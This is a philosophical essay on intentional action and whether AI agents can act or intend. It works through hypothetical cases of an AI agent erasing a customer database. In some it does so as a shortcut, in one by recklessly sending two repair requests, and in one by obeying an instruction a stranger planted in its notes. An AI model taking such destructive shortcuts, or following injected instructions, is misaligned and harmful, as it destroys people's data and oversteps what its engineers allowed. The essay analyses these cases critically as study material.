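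The pattern is very robust. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) presented the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, and 90.5% called the harm intentional, while 7.5% called the help intentional. The gap was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among natives, and about 11 points larger among people in managerial positions than among others.

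The interpretation of this pattern is much more controversial. Knobe suggested that people call bad side effects intentional more readily than good ones because they are more willing to blame than to praise. Some philosophers conclude that the concept of intentional action is itself partly moral. Others think that participants assume things about the chairman's attitude that aren't in the story, or that blaming him leads them to make a mistake. If it is a mistake, the experiment is evidence about how people react to callous behavior, but it doesn't settle what doing something intentionally is.

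The results are good evidence for Bratman's claim that concern with responsibility affects how we use the word "intentional". They fit less well with his tentative suggestion that a side effect is intentional only if the person is not indifferent to it. The chairman says he is indifferent to the harm, yet most people still call it intentional.

The argument from the linked games doesn't depend on any of this. Nobody blames a man for hitting a target in a video game, so blame cannot be why we say he hit it intentionally.

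### An AI agent with two solutions

Software engineers and AI agents often have reason to try incompatible solutions at once. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a program that keeps crashing. The agent thinks either a newer or an older version of some component might fix the crashes, but the program can use only one version. It makes two copies of the program, tries one version in each, and plans to keep whichever passes the tests first. If each version has an independent 0.3 chance of working, the agent finds a repair with probability 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. This is higher than the player's 0.42 because nothing shuts down if both versions work, and the agent can discard one.

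If AI agents can intend things, Bratman's account suggests that an engineer would need to look at the rest of this agent's work to tell what it intended. The commands that install the newer version might be the same whether or not it intended to install that version in particular. Suppose that before either test has finished, the agent starts rewriting the rest of the program in a way that requires the newer version. It is then treating that version as settled, which is evidence that it intended to install it. If everything else it does would work with either version, it probably intended only to repair the program one way or the other.

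Harman argued that someone who tries to defeat a power station's security system as a test need not intend to defeat it. Ludwig thinks that this confuses two senses of "try". A person can try a security system the way she might try a new diet, to test it. But if she tests it by trying to break in, then breaking in is her goal. If Ludwig is right, an AI agent that an engineer has asked to break into a system as a test may well intend to break in, and this is acceptable because the engineer asked for it.

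### The verdict on the double repair

The erasure in the double repair was the agent's own action, if the agent can act at all. It deliberately sent a request to erase the live database, and the system carried out the request. Even if Ludwig is right that the agent was only trying to carry out one repair or the other, it sent that request as part of trying.

The agent probably did not intend the erasure. It knew that the system would cancel one of the two requests, so it could not consistently intend both, and nothing suggests that it preferred the erasure to the reset. An AI agent might be irrational, though, and a written plan that treated both repairs as settled would be some evidence that it intended both. Under Núñez's weaker demand, it could have intended both without being irrational, as long as it didn't know which request would arrive first.

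The agent erased the live database intentionally, although it did not intend to erase it, but this is harder to decide than the player's case. The player could steer his missile until it hit, whereas the agent could do nothing more once it had sent its requests, and which of them arrived first was a matter of luck. That gives some reason to say that all the agent did intentionally was carry out one or other of the two repairs. But the case is like that of a woman who posts letters accepting two jobs, one in Leeds and one in York, knowing that the first letter to arrive will bind her. If the Leeds letter arrives first, she can hardly tell her new employer that she did not accept the job intentionally, because each letter accepted one definite job. Each of the agent's requests was likewise for one definite thing.

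"I didn't intend to" is therefore a poor excuse in the double repair. Unlike in the mix-up, the agent knew it was asking to erase customers' records. It did so even though a harmless repair was available, and it left to chance which request would arrive first. This is close to what lawyers call recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The engineer would have good reason to ask why the agent did not send the reset alone and wait to see whether it worked.

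## Criteria that do not start from intention

Bratman thought that the man playing the linked video games hits target 1 intentionally in part because he steers his missile towards it. Harry Frankfurt thought that this kind of control is what makes a movement an action at all, and that even a spider has it. Other philosophers start from the power to make things happen, or from our practice of holding one another responsible. If one of these approaches works, we may not need to settle whether an AI agent can intend anything before we say whether it erased a database.

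### The unnerved climber

Much of the interest in other criteria comes from a case Davidson described in 1973. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to escape the weight and danger, and knows he could do so by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip on the rope. His desire and belief caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he never chose to let go.

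The climber is a bigger problem for causal theories of action than the wild pigs, because the man who stampeded the pigs did fire his gun on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can build a similar case against any theory on which a movement is an intentional action if and only if certain mental states caused it, because any such states might cause the movement through a fit of nerves. One possible repair is to add that the climber came to *want* to loosen his hold. Butterfill, in *Lecture 14*, quotes Davidson's reply that this would not help, because we would still have to ask how that want made his hands move.

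In 2007 Markus Schlosser proposed a different repair, which requires that in an intentional action the mental states cause the movement because of their content, meaning what they are about. The climber's wish loosens his grip by causing nervousness, and nervousness has no content, so Schlosser concluded that the content of the wish played no part in loosening the grip.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, replies that the content mattered at every stage. The climber grew nervous because he was thinking of dropping his companion, and a plan to have a drink after the climb would not have made him nervous. His grip then failed because he was nervous, as can easily happen to a nervous climber. Di Nucci grants that the climber did not loosen his hold *in the light of* his nervousness, so Schlosser was right that something is missing, and Di Nucci thinks it is control.

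### Guidance

Frankfurt made control central in "The Problem of Action" (1978). He objected to distinguishing actions from mere happenings by what comes before them. If only their causes differed, a woman raising her arm could not tell that she was raising it from what was going on at the time. She would have to know what had caused the movement. She could also lose all connection with her arm at the moment her action began. But Frankfurt thought that people who are acting must be in touch with their movements while they are making them.

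He called the relevant kind of control *guidance*, and he defined it in two stages. Behaviour is *purposive* if it meets two conditions:

- Its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for forces which would otherwise interfere with it.
- What explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments.

A cyclist's riding is purposive, unlike the flow of water in a stream. When a gust of wind pushes her off course and she steers back, the wind explains the push but not the steering. When the water meets a stone and flows round it, the stone explains both the obstruction and the detour.

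Purposive behaviour is an action only if the agent guides it. Carafa mentions Frankfurt's example of a pupil that dilates when the light fades. The movement is purposive, but it is a reflex that the person does not guide.

An agent can guide a movement without adjusting it. Frankfurt imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never touches the wheel or the brake. He still guides the car's movement, because he is prepared to intervene and can do so fairly effectively. Di Nucci calls this a passive form of control. It has to be passive, because if controlling a movement always required a further action, we would be explaining action in terms of action.

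The climber has no such control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes related tests, by Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith, that he fails. One test is whether a movement is *sensitive* to the circumstances, meaning that it would have changed suitably if they had been different. If the rope had been stickier, a climber letting go on purpose would have pulled his fingers free, but the unnerved climber would not have adjusted his movements. Another test is whether *feedback*, information that reaches the agent during the movement, alters the rest of it. A climber letting go on purpose who noticed that a safety latch still held the rope to his hips would have undone the latch.

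We can accept these tests and still hold that actions have mental causes. Kieran Setiya, for example, says a desire must both set off the behaviour and keep guiding it. Frankfurt held the more radical view that whether a movement is under someone's guidance does not depend on what came before it.

Engineers can run both tests on an AI agent. Suppose they make its erase command fail with a message that another program has locked the database. If the agent finds the other program, closes it and sends the command again, its attempt to erase the database is sensitive to obstacles in the way Frankfurt required. If it reports success whatever message comes back, there is much less reason to think it is guiding anything beyond its own text.

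### The spider

Frankfurt also argued from animals. A spider walking across a table is active, but it is passive if you pick it up and move its legs with your fingers. He thought the same contrast holds between a person who raises her arm and a person whose arm somebody else lifts. Since the contrast exists in spiders, he argued, we cannot explain it by concepts that do not apply to them, and he took these to include concepts of the higher faculties that people use when they act.

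The lecture slides *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* record a student's objection that spiders may have intentions. The objection is fair for some spiders, such as *Portia labiata*, an unusually clever species from the Philippines that stalks other spiders, including ones that spit. The slides also quote the philosopher Denis Buehler, who thinks that spiders very likely lack intentions made up of concepts, although many animals without such intentions control their behaviour flexibly. Frankfurt needed only one creature that moves its own legs without intending to, so he could still be right even if *Portia* has intentions.

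A defender of Davidson could instead deny that the two contrasts are the same. Perhaps spiders and people are active in different ways, as Anscombe's distinction between human actions and mere acts of a human being might suggest. But then we would need an account of what the spider does, and intention would not help us give one. Pacherie (2026) complains in *Agency* that philosophers in general have taken human intentional action as their model, which makes it difficult to say anything positive about simpler agents.

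### Whose guidance it is

Alfred Mele objected that an account of action based on guidance still depends on mental causes. The coasting driver is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, and Mele thought this satisfaction required some desire or intention about how the car should move. It is natural to say that the driver coasts *because* he wants to.

Di Nucci replies that this may be true of the driver but does not have to be. The driver might intend only to get home, and let the car roll because coasting does not interfere with that, without forming an intention to coast. This is a good reply to the claim that each guided movement needs its own intention. But the driver still has an aim, and it is hard to see how he could do without one, because an adjustment can only compensate for something if there is a course to return to. This is a modest requirement for an AI agent, since we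 can often identify the course from its task and the errors it corrects.

The dilation of the pupil is a more troublesome case. Frankfurt had to separate guidance by the agent from guidance by a mechanism inside the agent, which is close to the distinction he set out to explain, between doing something and having it happen to you. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds problems with all the versions that others have built on Frankfurt's theory, and recommends going back to Anscombe.

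A defender could say that guidance belongs to the agent when it responds to the agent's other aims. A person's pupils widen in the dark whether or not she wants to see, but when she walks, she adjusts her steps to suit her aims. This criterion is vague, but it gives a clear answer about the fault. Suppose the surrounding software resends any command that fails, and keeps resending the leftover erase command until the live database is empty. The resending is purposive by Frankfurt's definition. But it would continue whatever task the engineer had set, and the model cannot adjust anything because it has not yet started. The erasure is therefore not the agent's action, just as the widening of a pupil is not a person's action.

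The planted instruction raises the question of whether the guidance belongs to the agent or to the stranger. In an example from Di Nucci, Ian shoots at Jen, and the bullet follows exactly the path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero takes control of it halfway and steers it to the target. Di Nucci concludes that the superhero, not Ian, killed Jen. A stranger who broke into the agent's session and typed each command herself would be like the superhero. The stranger in the database case only hid a line in the notes and left. If the erase command had failed, the agent would have had to find a way round the problem, so the guidance, and therefore the action, belonged to the agent.

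Di Nucci also considers a superhero who follows the bullet, ready to correct it, but never needs to. He thinks Ian and the superhero might both have guidance and both have killed Jen. By the same reasoning, an engineer who watched an AI agent's commands, ready to correct any that would fail, would share in what the agent did.

The example of Ian shows that a guidance requirement can also be too strict. Di Nucci holds that Ian killed Jen only if he controlled the events that directly caused her death. But the queen who poured poison into the king's ear certainly killed him, although she had no control over the poison once it was there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who uses her right arm to push her paralysed left arm. Moving her right arm is an action under her direct control, and the left arm's movement is an effect of it. It is more plausible to require guidance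 only for actions under the agent's direct control, and to attribute their effects to the agent through the accordion effect. The agent in the hidden-link case guided its command to the test database, so it also erased the live one, although it had no control over the link.

### Acid and zinc

For Alvarez and Hyman, to act is to exercise a causal power, the power to make an event of a certain kind happen. Acid has the power to dissolve zinc, so it acts when it dissolves a lump of zinc. Oxygen acts when it rusts iron, and beavers act when they build dams. People can also choose, for reasons, whether to exercise their powers, but Alvarez and Hyman regard that as one special kind of agency.

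Richard Taylor and Roderick Chisholm held the older view that agents cause their *actions*. This leads to a regress. If a woman causes her raising of her arm, we can ask whether her causing it is also an action. If it is, she must cause that too, and so on without end. If it isn't, we need a principle to tell us which causings are actions, and Alvarez and Hyman can find none that works. They avoid the regress by saying that she causes only the result, her arm's rising, and that her action is her causing of that result.

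Events in her nerves also cause her arm to rise, but they do not replace her as the cause. They help explain how she can raise it, just as chemistry explains how acid can corrode metal. It would be odd to conclude from the chemistry that the acid did nothing. Similarly, pointing out that a language model only multiplies numbers begins to explain how it could erase a database, but gives no reason to deny that it did.

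Taylor denied that acid could be an agent, because it never makes sense to say that it is "up to" the acid whether it dissolves the zinc. Alvarez and Hyman reply that this shows only that acid has no choice about exercising its power. Taylor also thought that inanimate things are always passive, but whether something is passive depends on the event. A boxer is active when he throws a punch and passive when he takes one. Some inanimate things, such as volcanoes and the sun, do not seem wholly passive, though sticks and stones may.

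In *Three Fallacies about Action*, Hyman objects to treating "active" and "voluntary" as the same thing. Someone who kicks her husband in her sleep is active but doesn't kick him voluntarily, and a patient who chose to have a tooth out is passive while the dentist pulls it.

### Whether this makes agency too cheap

If acid counts as an agent, learning that an AI agent erased the live database may tell us very little about accountability, since we don't hold acid accountable for its effects. Krause says in *Agency* that we reserve accountability for sources of activity that are more than causes because they can respond to ideas of what ought to be, such as principles of justice and the claims of other people. She calls only these sources "agents", which excludes acid.

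Alvarez and Hyman can accept everything Krause says about accountability and disagree only about the word. They never claimed that whatever acts must answer for what it does. They also doubt that people answer only for their actions. A man who lets someone die when he had a duty to care for her may do so intentionally and be to blame. But plausibly he did not cause her death, and if he didn't, letting her die was not an action on their view. If an agent can act without being accountable and be accountable without having acted, then failing to settle who is accountable is no objection to an account of action.

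I find no error in that reply, but it has a price.

The criterion no longer distinguishes an AI agent from the software update that resets someone's phone, since both have causal powers and exercise them. Deciding whether the agent should answer for the erasure requires a further distinction between agents that can choose for reasons and those that cannot.

When the fault occurred, something erased the live database, and on this view whatever erased it acted, but it is hard to say what that was. If the AI agent is the model alone, it had not yet exercised any power, and the surrounding software did the erasing. If the agent includes that software, the answer is less clear. Alvarez and Hyman warn against confusing what an agent does with what its parts do, which is a reason to treat the stray command like a tic, as something a part did rather than the agent. But we draw this distinction less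 carefully with machines. When a valve inside a dishwasher fails, we say that the dishwasher flooded the kitchen. Alvarez and Hyman quote Anthony Kenny's remark that it is often difficult to identify the exact agent in inanimate cases.

The case of the planted instruction is easier. The agent erased the live database, since it sent the command that emptied it, even though the stranger's instruction caused it to do so. Alvarez and Hyman say that inanimate agents are still agents even if they always need something to cause them to act. The stranger erased the database too, just as both the acid and the man who drops zinc into it destroy the zinc.

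### Hart and Geach

We could look at what people are doing when they say "He did it", instead of looking for a fact about the agent. Hart argued in a 1949 essay that such sentences mainly serve to ascribe responsibility. Duarte d'Almeida explains in *Geach and Ascriptivism* (2016) that Hart modelled this view on contract law. A student must learn that a contract requires two parties, an offer and an acceptance, but also what can follow the word "unless", because a contract that meets all the positive conditions may still fail, for example because of fraud. Hart called such concepts *defeasible*.

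Hart thought that action was a defeasible concept too. Suppose we see Smith's hand strike a woman and say, "Smith hit her." We may then learn that she got in his way while he was hammering in a nail, that she was about to attack him with a hammer, that a bully forced him to do it, or that he is mad. Hart thought that in each case we would no longer say "He did it" without qualification, although the blow is not in doubt. He concluded that our first remark did more than describe the blow. He also thought it was a mistake to look for one mental element, such as an intention, that is missing in all these cases.

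Peter Geach replied in 1960 that Hart had confused what a sentence means with what people do by asserting it. The following argument is clearly valid:

1. If the agent erased the live database, the engineer will have to restore it.
2. The agent erased the live database.
3. So the engineer will have to restore it.

Someone who asserts only the first line does not accuse the agent. But "the agent erased the live database" must mean the same in both lines, or the conclusion would not follow. So its meaning cannot consist in accusing the agent. Geach also complained that Hart had chosen his examples badly. Most of what people do is neither wrong nor suspicious, and we don't pass a verdict on a man by saying that he watered his tomatoes.

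Hart accepted Geach's criticism and disowned the essay, but Duarte d'Almeida thinks the criticism did not require him to. Hart's main argument, that action is defeasible, did not depend on any theory about what we do with words. He even allowed that verbs of action have an important descriptive use.

This answers Geach's objection to Hart, but the argument from defeasibility has its own weakness. If Smith struck the woman to defend himself, we withdraw the accusation, but he still hit her. Likewise, the woman at gunpoint still handed over her wallet. Hart's view can't accommodate these cases, because it implies that an excuse that defeats the ascription of responsibility also defeats the claim that the person acted.

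### What it is reasonable to expect

Paprzycka (1997), in *Social Anatomy of Action*, tries to keep responsibility central while avoiding this result. She keeps the form of Davidson's criterion but replaces intention with reasonable expectation, so that an event is someone's action if, under some description, it would be reasonable to expect it *of* them. Expecting something of a person is different from predicting it. You may predict that your brother will snore, but you don't expect it of him in the way you expect him to return your car.

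The proposal covers some actions that give Davidson trouble. The woman who winds her hair round her finger without noticing may not intend to, but a photographer could reasonably have expected her to do it, or to stop, if he had asked. According to its abstract, *Social Anatomy of Action* also excludes cases like the climber's, presumably because once he had lost his nerve, other people's expectations would not have changed what his hands did.

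This may seem circular. We hold people responsible for things because they did them, so it seems we can't explain their doing those things by their being responsible. Paprzycka identifies this priority of action over responsibility as the fundamental problem for Hart. She answers by starting from responsibility for a *task*. A babysitter is responsible for putting the children to bed before she has done anything, and nobody is blaming her.

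Judging what is "reasonable" could still involve judging blame, but Paprzycka distinguishes two concepts of reasonableness. Expecting a colleague to polish your shoes is unreasonable in one sense, because you have no right to ask, but reasonable in another, because he is able to do it. If action depends only on the second sense, we can determine whether something was an agent's action without first deciding whether to blame the agent.

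The criterion is still circular in a smaller way. An arm that rises in a spasm does not seem to satisfy a request to raise it, because the person has not raised it, and that reason relies on the idea of action. A defender can avoid the circle by saying that the spasm does satisfy the request on the face of it, but is not an action because the arm would have risen whatever anyone had asked. The criterion then depends mostly on the person's ability to do as others ask, which is fairly close to Frankfurt's guidance.

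Hart's view is circular for anyone who wants to know whether an AI agent should answer for an erasure. We would have to decide that the agent was responsible before we could say that it had erased anything, so the erasure could not be a reason for holding it responsible. *Rethinking Responsibility in the Digital Age*, which draws on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, goes further and treats people as becoming responsible when others impute events to them in a story about what happened. This may well describe how a company finds someone to blame after an accident. But companies sometimes blame the wrong person, and to say that they were wrong, we need some fact about who did what that does not depend on the story.

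In the case of the fault, both Hart and Paprzycka can deny that the agent acted. On Hart's account, an engineer who saw the agent's name in the log might at first say that it had erased the live database, but she would take this back when she found the bug. By Paprzycka's standard, nobody could reasonably have expected anything of the model at that moment, because it had not started.

Hart's and Paprzycka's accounts differ on the planted instruction. Hart held that coercion and madness can defeat the claim that a person did something, and he would probably have said the same of some kinds of deception. If the stranger's line is a good enough excuse for the agent, then on his view we should not say without qualification that the agent erased the database. On Paprzycka's account, the erasure is the agent's action, because it is reasonable to expect such an agent to erase a database when instructed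 to. Whether it was also reasonable to expect the agent to ignore an order hidden in somebody's notes is a separate question that bears on blame.

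## Whether an AI agent can intend or try

Most of the verdicts on the database cases are conditional. In the mix-up, for example, the AI agent erased the live database if it can act intentionally, or at least try to. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, points out that philosophers of action rarely ask whether such a condition holds. They usually ask whether a person did something or whether it happened to her, and they assume she can act because hardly anyone doubts it. We can't assume this about an infant, an insect or an AI agent.

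Wong thinks that AI researchers have assumed it anyway. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines AI as the study of agents that perceive their surroundings and perform actions, but does not defend the idea that such systems perform any. We can set out Wong's complaint as an argument:

1. A system's behaviour includes actions only if the system can act.
2. Researchers have assumed that AI systems can act, but have not shown it.
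3. So we are not yet entitled to call any of an AI system's behaviour an action.

This shows only that somebody needs to argue that AI systems can act, not that they can't. Being able to tell the mix-up from the fault isn't enough to make that case. Wong similarly contrasts an output that a system has learned to produce with one caused by a glitch in its circuits. But we can also tell a dishwasher washing the plates from one flooding the kitchen through a broken valve, and this doesn't show that it washes the plates intentionally.

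Anyone who thinks that AI agents act has to deny the second premise. Wong describes two ways to look for evidence. One is to study the system's internal structure, as a physiologist would, and ask whether it has what agents need. The other is to watch the system's behavior, as a biologist would with a newly discovered species, and ask whether we can make sense of that behavior without treating the system as an agent.

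### Explaining behaviour by goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the second approach. Someone playing chess against a computer can usually predict that it will protect its queen, even if she knows nothing about its code. She does this by treating it as if it wanted to win and knew the rules, which Dennett called taking the *intentional stance*. He held that any system whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict in this way is an intentional system, whatever is inside it.

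List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defends a more cautious version. A driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, but being able to drive does not consist in having a licence. Similarly, List suggests, the success of explanations that mention a system's goals is evidence that it really has goals, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence of gravity. His argument is then:

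1. If we need to mention a system's beliefs and goals to explain its behaviour well, we have good reason to think that it has beliefs and goals.
2. We need to mention beliefs and goals to explain the behaviour of some AI systems well.
3. So we have good reason to think that some AI systems have beliefs and goals.

The shortcut makes the second premise plausible. The engineer wants to know whether the agent would have left the live database alone if nothing in it had referred to the test records. The explanation that the agent erased the database to get rid of those references answers her question, whereas a record of every multiplication in the model would show only how the erase command came about.

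List holds that an agent acts on its goals only if its intention makes a difference to what it does. He sets two conditions for this, which can be seen when a committee member raises her arm to vote yes. If she had not intended to vote yes, she would not have raised her arm, and if she had intended to vote yes in slightly different circumstances, she would still have raised it. No exact state of her brain meets the second condition as well as her intention does, because in slightly different circumstances a different brain state would have raised her arm.

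Some critics deny the second premise because they think a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together from statistical patterns. List replies with an argument from Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that accurate beliefs may be useful for predicting text, so training a model to predict text may produce states that work like beliefs. He also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models encode where places are and when events happened, in a form that stays stable across differently worded prompts. This finding is better evidence of beliefs than of goals, since a model can represent where Toronto is without aiming to get anyone there.

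Other critics object that an AI system is only a mechanism. List replies that people are also mechanisms if we describe them by their neurons, yet we can't explain how they vote without mentioning what they want. He adds that engineers have a reason to design systems with stable goals, because their behaviour would be easier to explain. This is a good reason to build such systems, but it isn't evidence that anyone has built one.

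Chai and Railton make a different case, starting from very simple creatures. A sponge larva has only the beginnings of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. Its movements are organised around a task, unlike those of a grain of sand that might drift along the same path. Chai and Railton claim that any system organised in this way is an agent to some degree, and that AI agents built on language models have enough of the seven capacities they list to be agents to a fairly high degree.

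Someone who thinks action requires understanding would deny that the larva is an agent, or would say that its kind of agency has little to do with intention. That reply has some force, because Chai and Railton show how agency could come in degrees but don't identify the degree at which a system begins to intend things. They also think some of what a language model appears to have isn't real, since they say that chatbots lack a unified self and that a chatbot's supportiveness is a shallow simulation.

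### Borrowed goals

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, discusses a program that monitors people's mental health. When the signs are unclear, it overestimates the risk that a user will harm herself. We can't fully explain this by how the software works, because it makes sense only once we know that the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. Popa's argument is roughly as follows:

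1. An AI system's goals come from the people who design it, and any goals that it sets for itself are steps towards theirs.
2. A system whose goals depend on other people's in this way is not morally responsible for what it does.
3. So AI systems are not morally responsible for what they do.

Popa accepts that AI systems have a minimal kind of agency, so this is not an argument that they can't intend anything. That conclusion would also require the premise that nobody can intend a goal that came from someone else, which is false. When a courier delivers a parcel because her employer told her to, she still intends to deliver it.

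Chai and Railton agree that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, but deny that this prevents the systems from being agents. They mention AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. People had chosen winning as its goal, but it found its own means of winning. In the shortcut, erasing the live database was a means that the engineer never wanted anyone to use, so if anything intended the erasure, it was the agent. In the planted instruction, the aim came from a stranger, but the agent could still have intended the erasure, just as it could have intended to clear the test database when the engineer asked it to.

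### Sampling and meaning

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models have intentions of any kind that matters for responsibility. On his account, a person who looks into a yard and wrongly thinks there is a dog in it is mistaken, because the thought meant something to her. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is faulty but not mistaken, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet calls the aboutness of the person's thought *intrinsic intentionality* ("intentionality" is the philosopher's word for being about something) and says the thermometer's reading has only *derived* intentionality.

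Keshet's full argument concerns moral responsibility, but the part that bears on intention is short:

1. A system can commit itself to doing something only if its states are about things for the system itself.
2. The states of a language model are about things only for the people who interpret them.
3. So a language model can't commit itself to doing anything.

Dennett would deny the first premise, since he thinks having an intention is just being a system that we can explain well by attributing one to it. List can accept the first premise and deny the second. Keshet replies to both that treating a system as if it had beliefs does not make those beliefs meaningful to the system, and neither does the right pattern of inputs and outputs.

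Keshet supports the second premise partly by describing how the models work. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*. Keshet is right that a random pick is not a choice, but few people who think AI agents make choices attribute those choices to the randomness. As he notes, the software can also be set to take the most probable piece every time, which removes the randomness. If a model gives the erase command a probability of 0.99, sampling has little to do with why the command appears. Keshet needs to show that the computation behind the 0.99 does not amount to choosing either, and his remarks about randomness don't bear on that.

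He also argues that a model trained on text knows words only by their relations to other words. This is more persuasive about words like "dog" than about database names. An AI agent can send a command that changes crm-10, and if the command fails, it receives an error message and can try something else. Keshet also says that models learn by predicting human text and never from text they have sampled themselves, but this is true only of the first stage of training. Developers now usually follow it with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces its own attempts and a reward makes the successful kinds more likely.

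Keshet's last point is that a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding. This is good evidence that the model has no lasting commitment about promises. But to clear a database, an agent needs a commitment only for as long as the task lasts, and it can keep to a plan for that long because it has a record of its earlier moves.

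Still, no experiment on behaviour could refute Keshet's second premise, because whatever the behaviour, he would say it has meaning only for us. Researchers who want to test for intention have to define it differently.

### Intending an outcome

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a test. Suppose the outcome were guaranteed even if the agent did something else. If this would make the other act just as good for the agent, then the agent intended the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she might as well stay indoors,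 so she intends them to grow.

Both definitions assume that the agent values outcomes to different degrees and picks the act it expects to be best. To apply them to the databases, suppose the agent assigns 10 points to clearing the test database, −6 to hours of tedious work, and −2 to losing the live records.

In the shortcut, erasing the live database is worth 10 − 2 = 8 points, and removing the references one by one is worth 10 − 6 = 4. Just sending the command to clear the test database is worth nothing, because the system would refuse. But if the live database were going to be empty anyway, the references would be gone and the command would work, so just sending it would be worth 10 − 2 = 8. Since that is as good as what the agent did, the agent intended to empty the live database.

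The table compares this case with three others. In one, a version of the hidden-link case, the agent has read a warning about the link and clears the test database anyway.

| Case | Value to the agent of what it did | Alternative | Value of the alternative | Its value if the live database were empty anyway | Did it intend to empty the live database? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 8 | Send only the clear command | 0 | 8 | Yes |
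| Hidden link | 10, as far as it knows | Do nothing | 0 | −2 | No |
| Hidden link, with a warning | 8 | Do nothing | 0 | −2 | No |
| Mix-up | 10, as far as it knows | Do nothing | 0 | −2 | No |

Ward and colleagues' account treats the mix-up as Anscombe and Davidson would want. If crm-10 were going to be empty anyway, then as far as the agent knows, the test database would be clear and it could score 10 points by doing nothing. So the agent intended to empty crm-10 but not to empty the live database, although they are the same database. The account gives this result because it uses the agent's own picture of the world, in which "crm-10 is empty" and "the live database is empty" are separate facts.

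In the version with a warning, the agent knew that it would destroy the customers' records and did so anyway, like the chairman in Knobe's experiment who doesn't care about the environment. The test doesn't count this as intent. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that they define only direct intent, which excludes side effects that an agent is almost certain it will cause, so an engineer shouldn't treat a lack of intent under this test as an excuse.

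### Choosing what to compare

The simple idea fails when someone has more than one reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. He would still plant it if it made a difference to only one of them, so by the simple idea he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest *set* of outcomes such that Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if it made no difference to any of them. That set contains both deaths, so he intends both. Ward and colleagues adopt the same solution.

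The result also depends on which alternative we compare the choice with. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when he could have taken one that pays the same and pleases his parents. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. If it is the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this and think the right comparison depends on what people would normally expect the man to do.

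A more serious difficulty is that an agent can stop counting as intending an outcome once we split that outcome into separate events. Suppose we separate the emptying of the live database in the shortcut from the customers' loss of their records. The agent intended the emptying, because it removes the references. But the agent did not intend the customers' loss, because if the customers were going to lose their records anyway while the references stayed in place, sending only the clear command would be worth −2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem in a version of the trolley case, in which someone diverts a trolley so that it hits a man and stops before it reaches five others. The person who diverts the trolley intends the man's death if the model represents being hit and dying as one event, but not if it represents them as two.

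They suggest treating the two as one event when the agent can't imagine one without the other. This is sensible for people but hard to apply to a language model, because we don't know how to measure what it can imagine. The engineer could reasonably reply that emptying a database *is* losing the records in it, at least when there is no backup.

The two definitions differ on whether an agent can intend an outcome it can't influence. Ward and colleagues describe an app that recommends videos and benefits when its users keep watching. It benefits most when a user falls asleep with the app running, although nothing it recommends makes this more likely. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends the best outcome it considers possible. Ward and colleagues point out that this implies the app intends users to keep watching only in the case where they fall asleep, which is the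 one case it can't influence. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can't intend something that would have happened whatever it did.

In Bratman's linked video games, the player has a 0.42 chance of the reward, made up of a 0.21 chance that he hits only target 1 and a 0.21 chance that he hits only target 2. If each hit were going to happen anyway in just those circumstances, he could leave both games alone and still have the same chance. So under this definition, he intends to hit each target in the circumstances where he hits it. These intentions don't conflict, because he never hits both. This need not contradict Bratman, who asked what the player is committed to in advance, whereas Ward and colleagues set aside intentions about the future.

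The double repair is similar if we compare sending both requests with doing nothing. The agent then intended the erasure in the circumstances where that request arrived first. But it could also have sent the reset alone, which would have freed the test database without any loss. That option was better from the start, so we can't use the test to find what the agent gained by sending both requests instead. The definitions work only for agents that choose well by their own standards, so they may not work for a careless one.

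Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also doubt that "intend" is the right word when an outcome is unlikely. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win but doesn't intend to. It is also awkward to say that the buyer is trying to win, but natural to say it of someone playing a video game, perhaps because the player's skill affects the result.

### Tests on trained agents

Nobody can look up how many points a language model gives to a set of customer records, so Ward and colleagues offer a second definition that refers only to behaviour. Under it, an agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does when we guarantee that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always adapts in the best possible way and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. For other systems, the behavioural definition can count far too much as intended. By this definition, a thermostat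 intends to warm the room, because it turns the heating off when the sun has already warmed the room. Ward and colleagues reply that the definition is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles an ideal agent.

They first applied it to programs that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues placed the coin directly in front of the character, and the program ignored it and carried on to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that the program had not been running to the end in order to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was right in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

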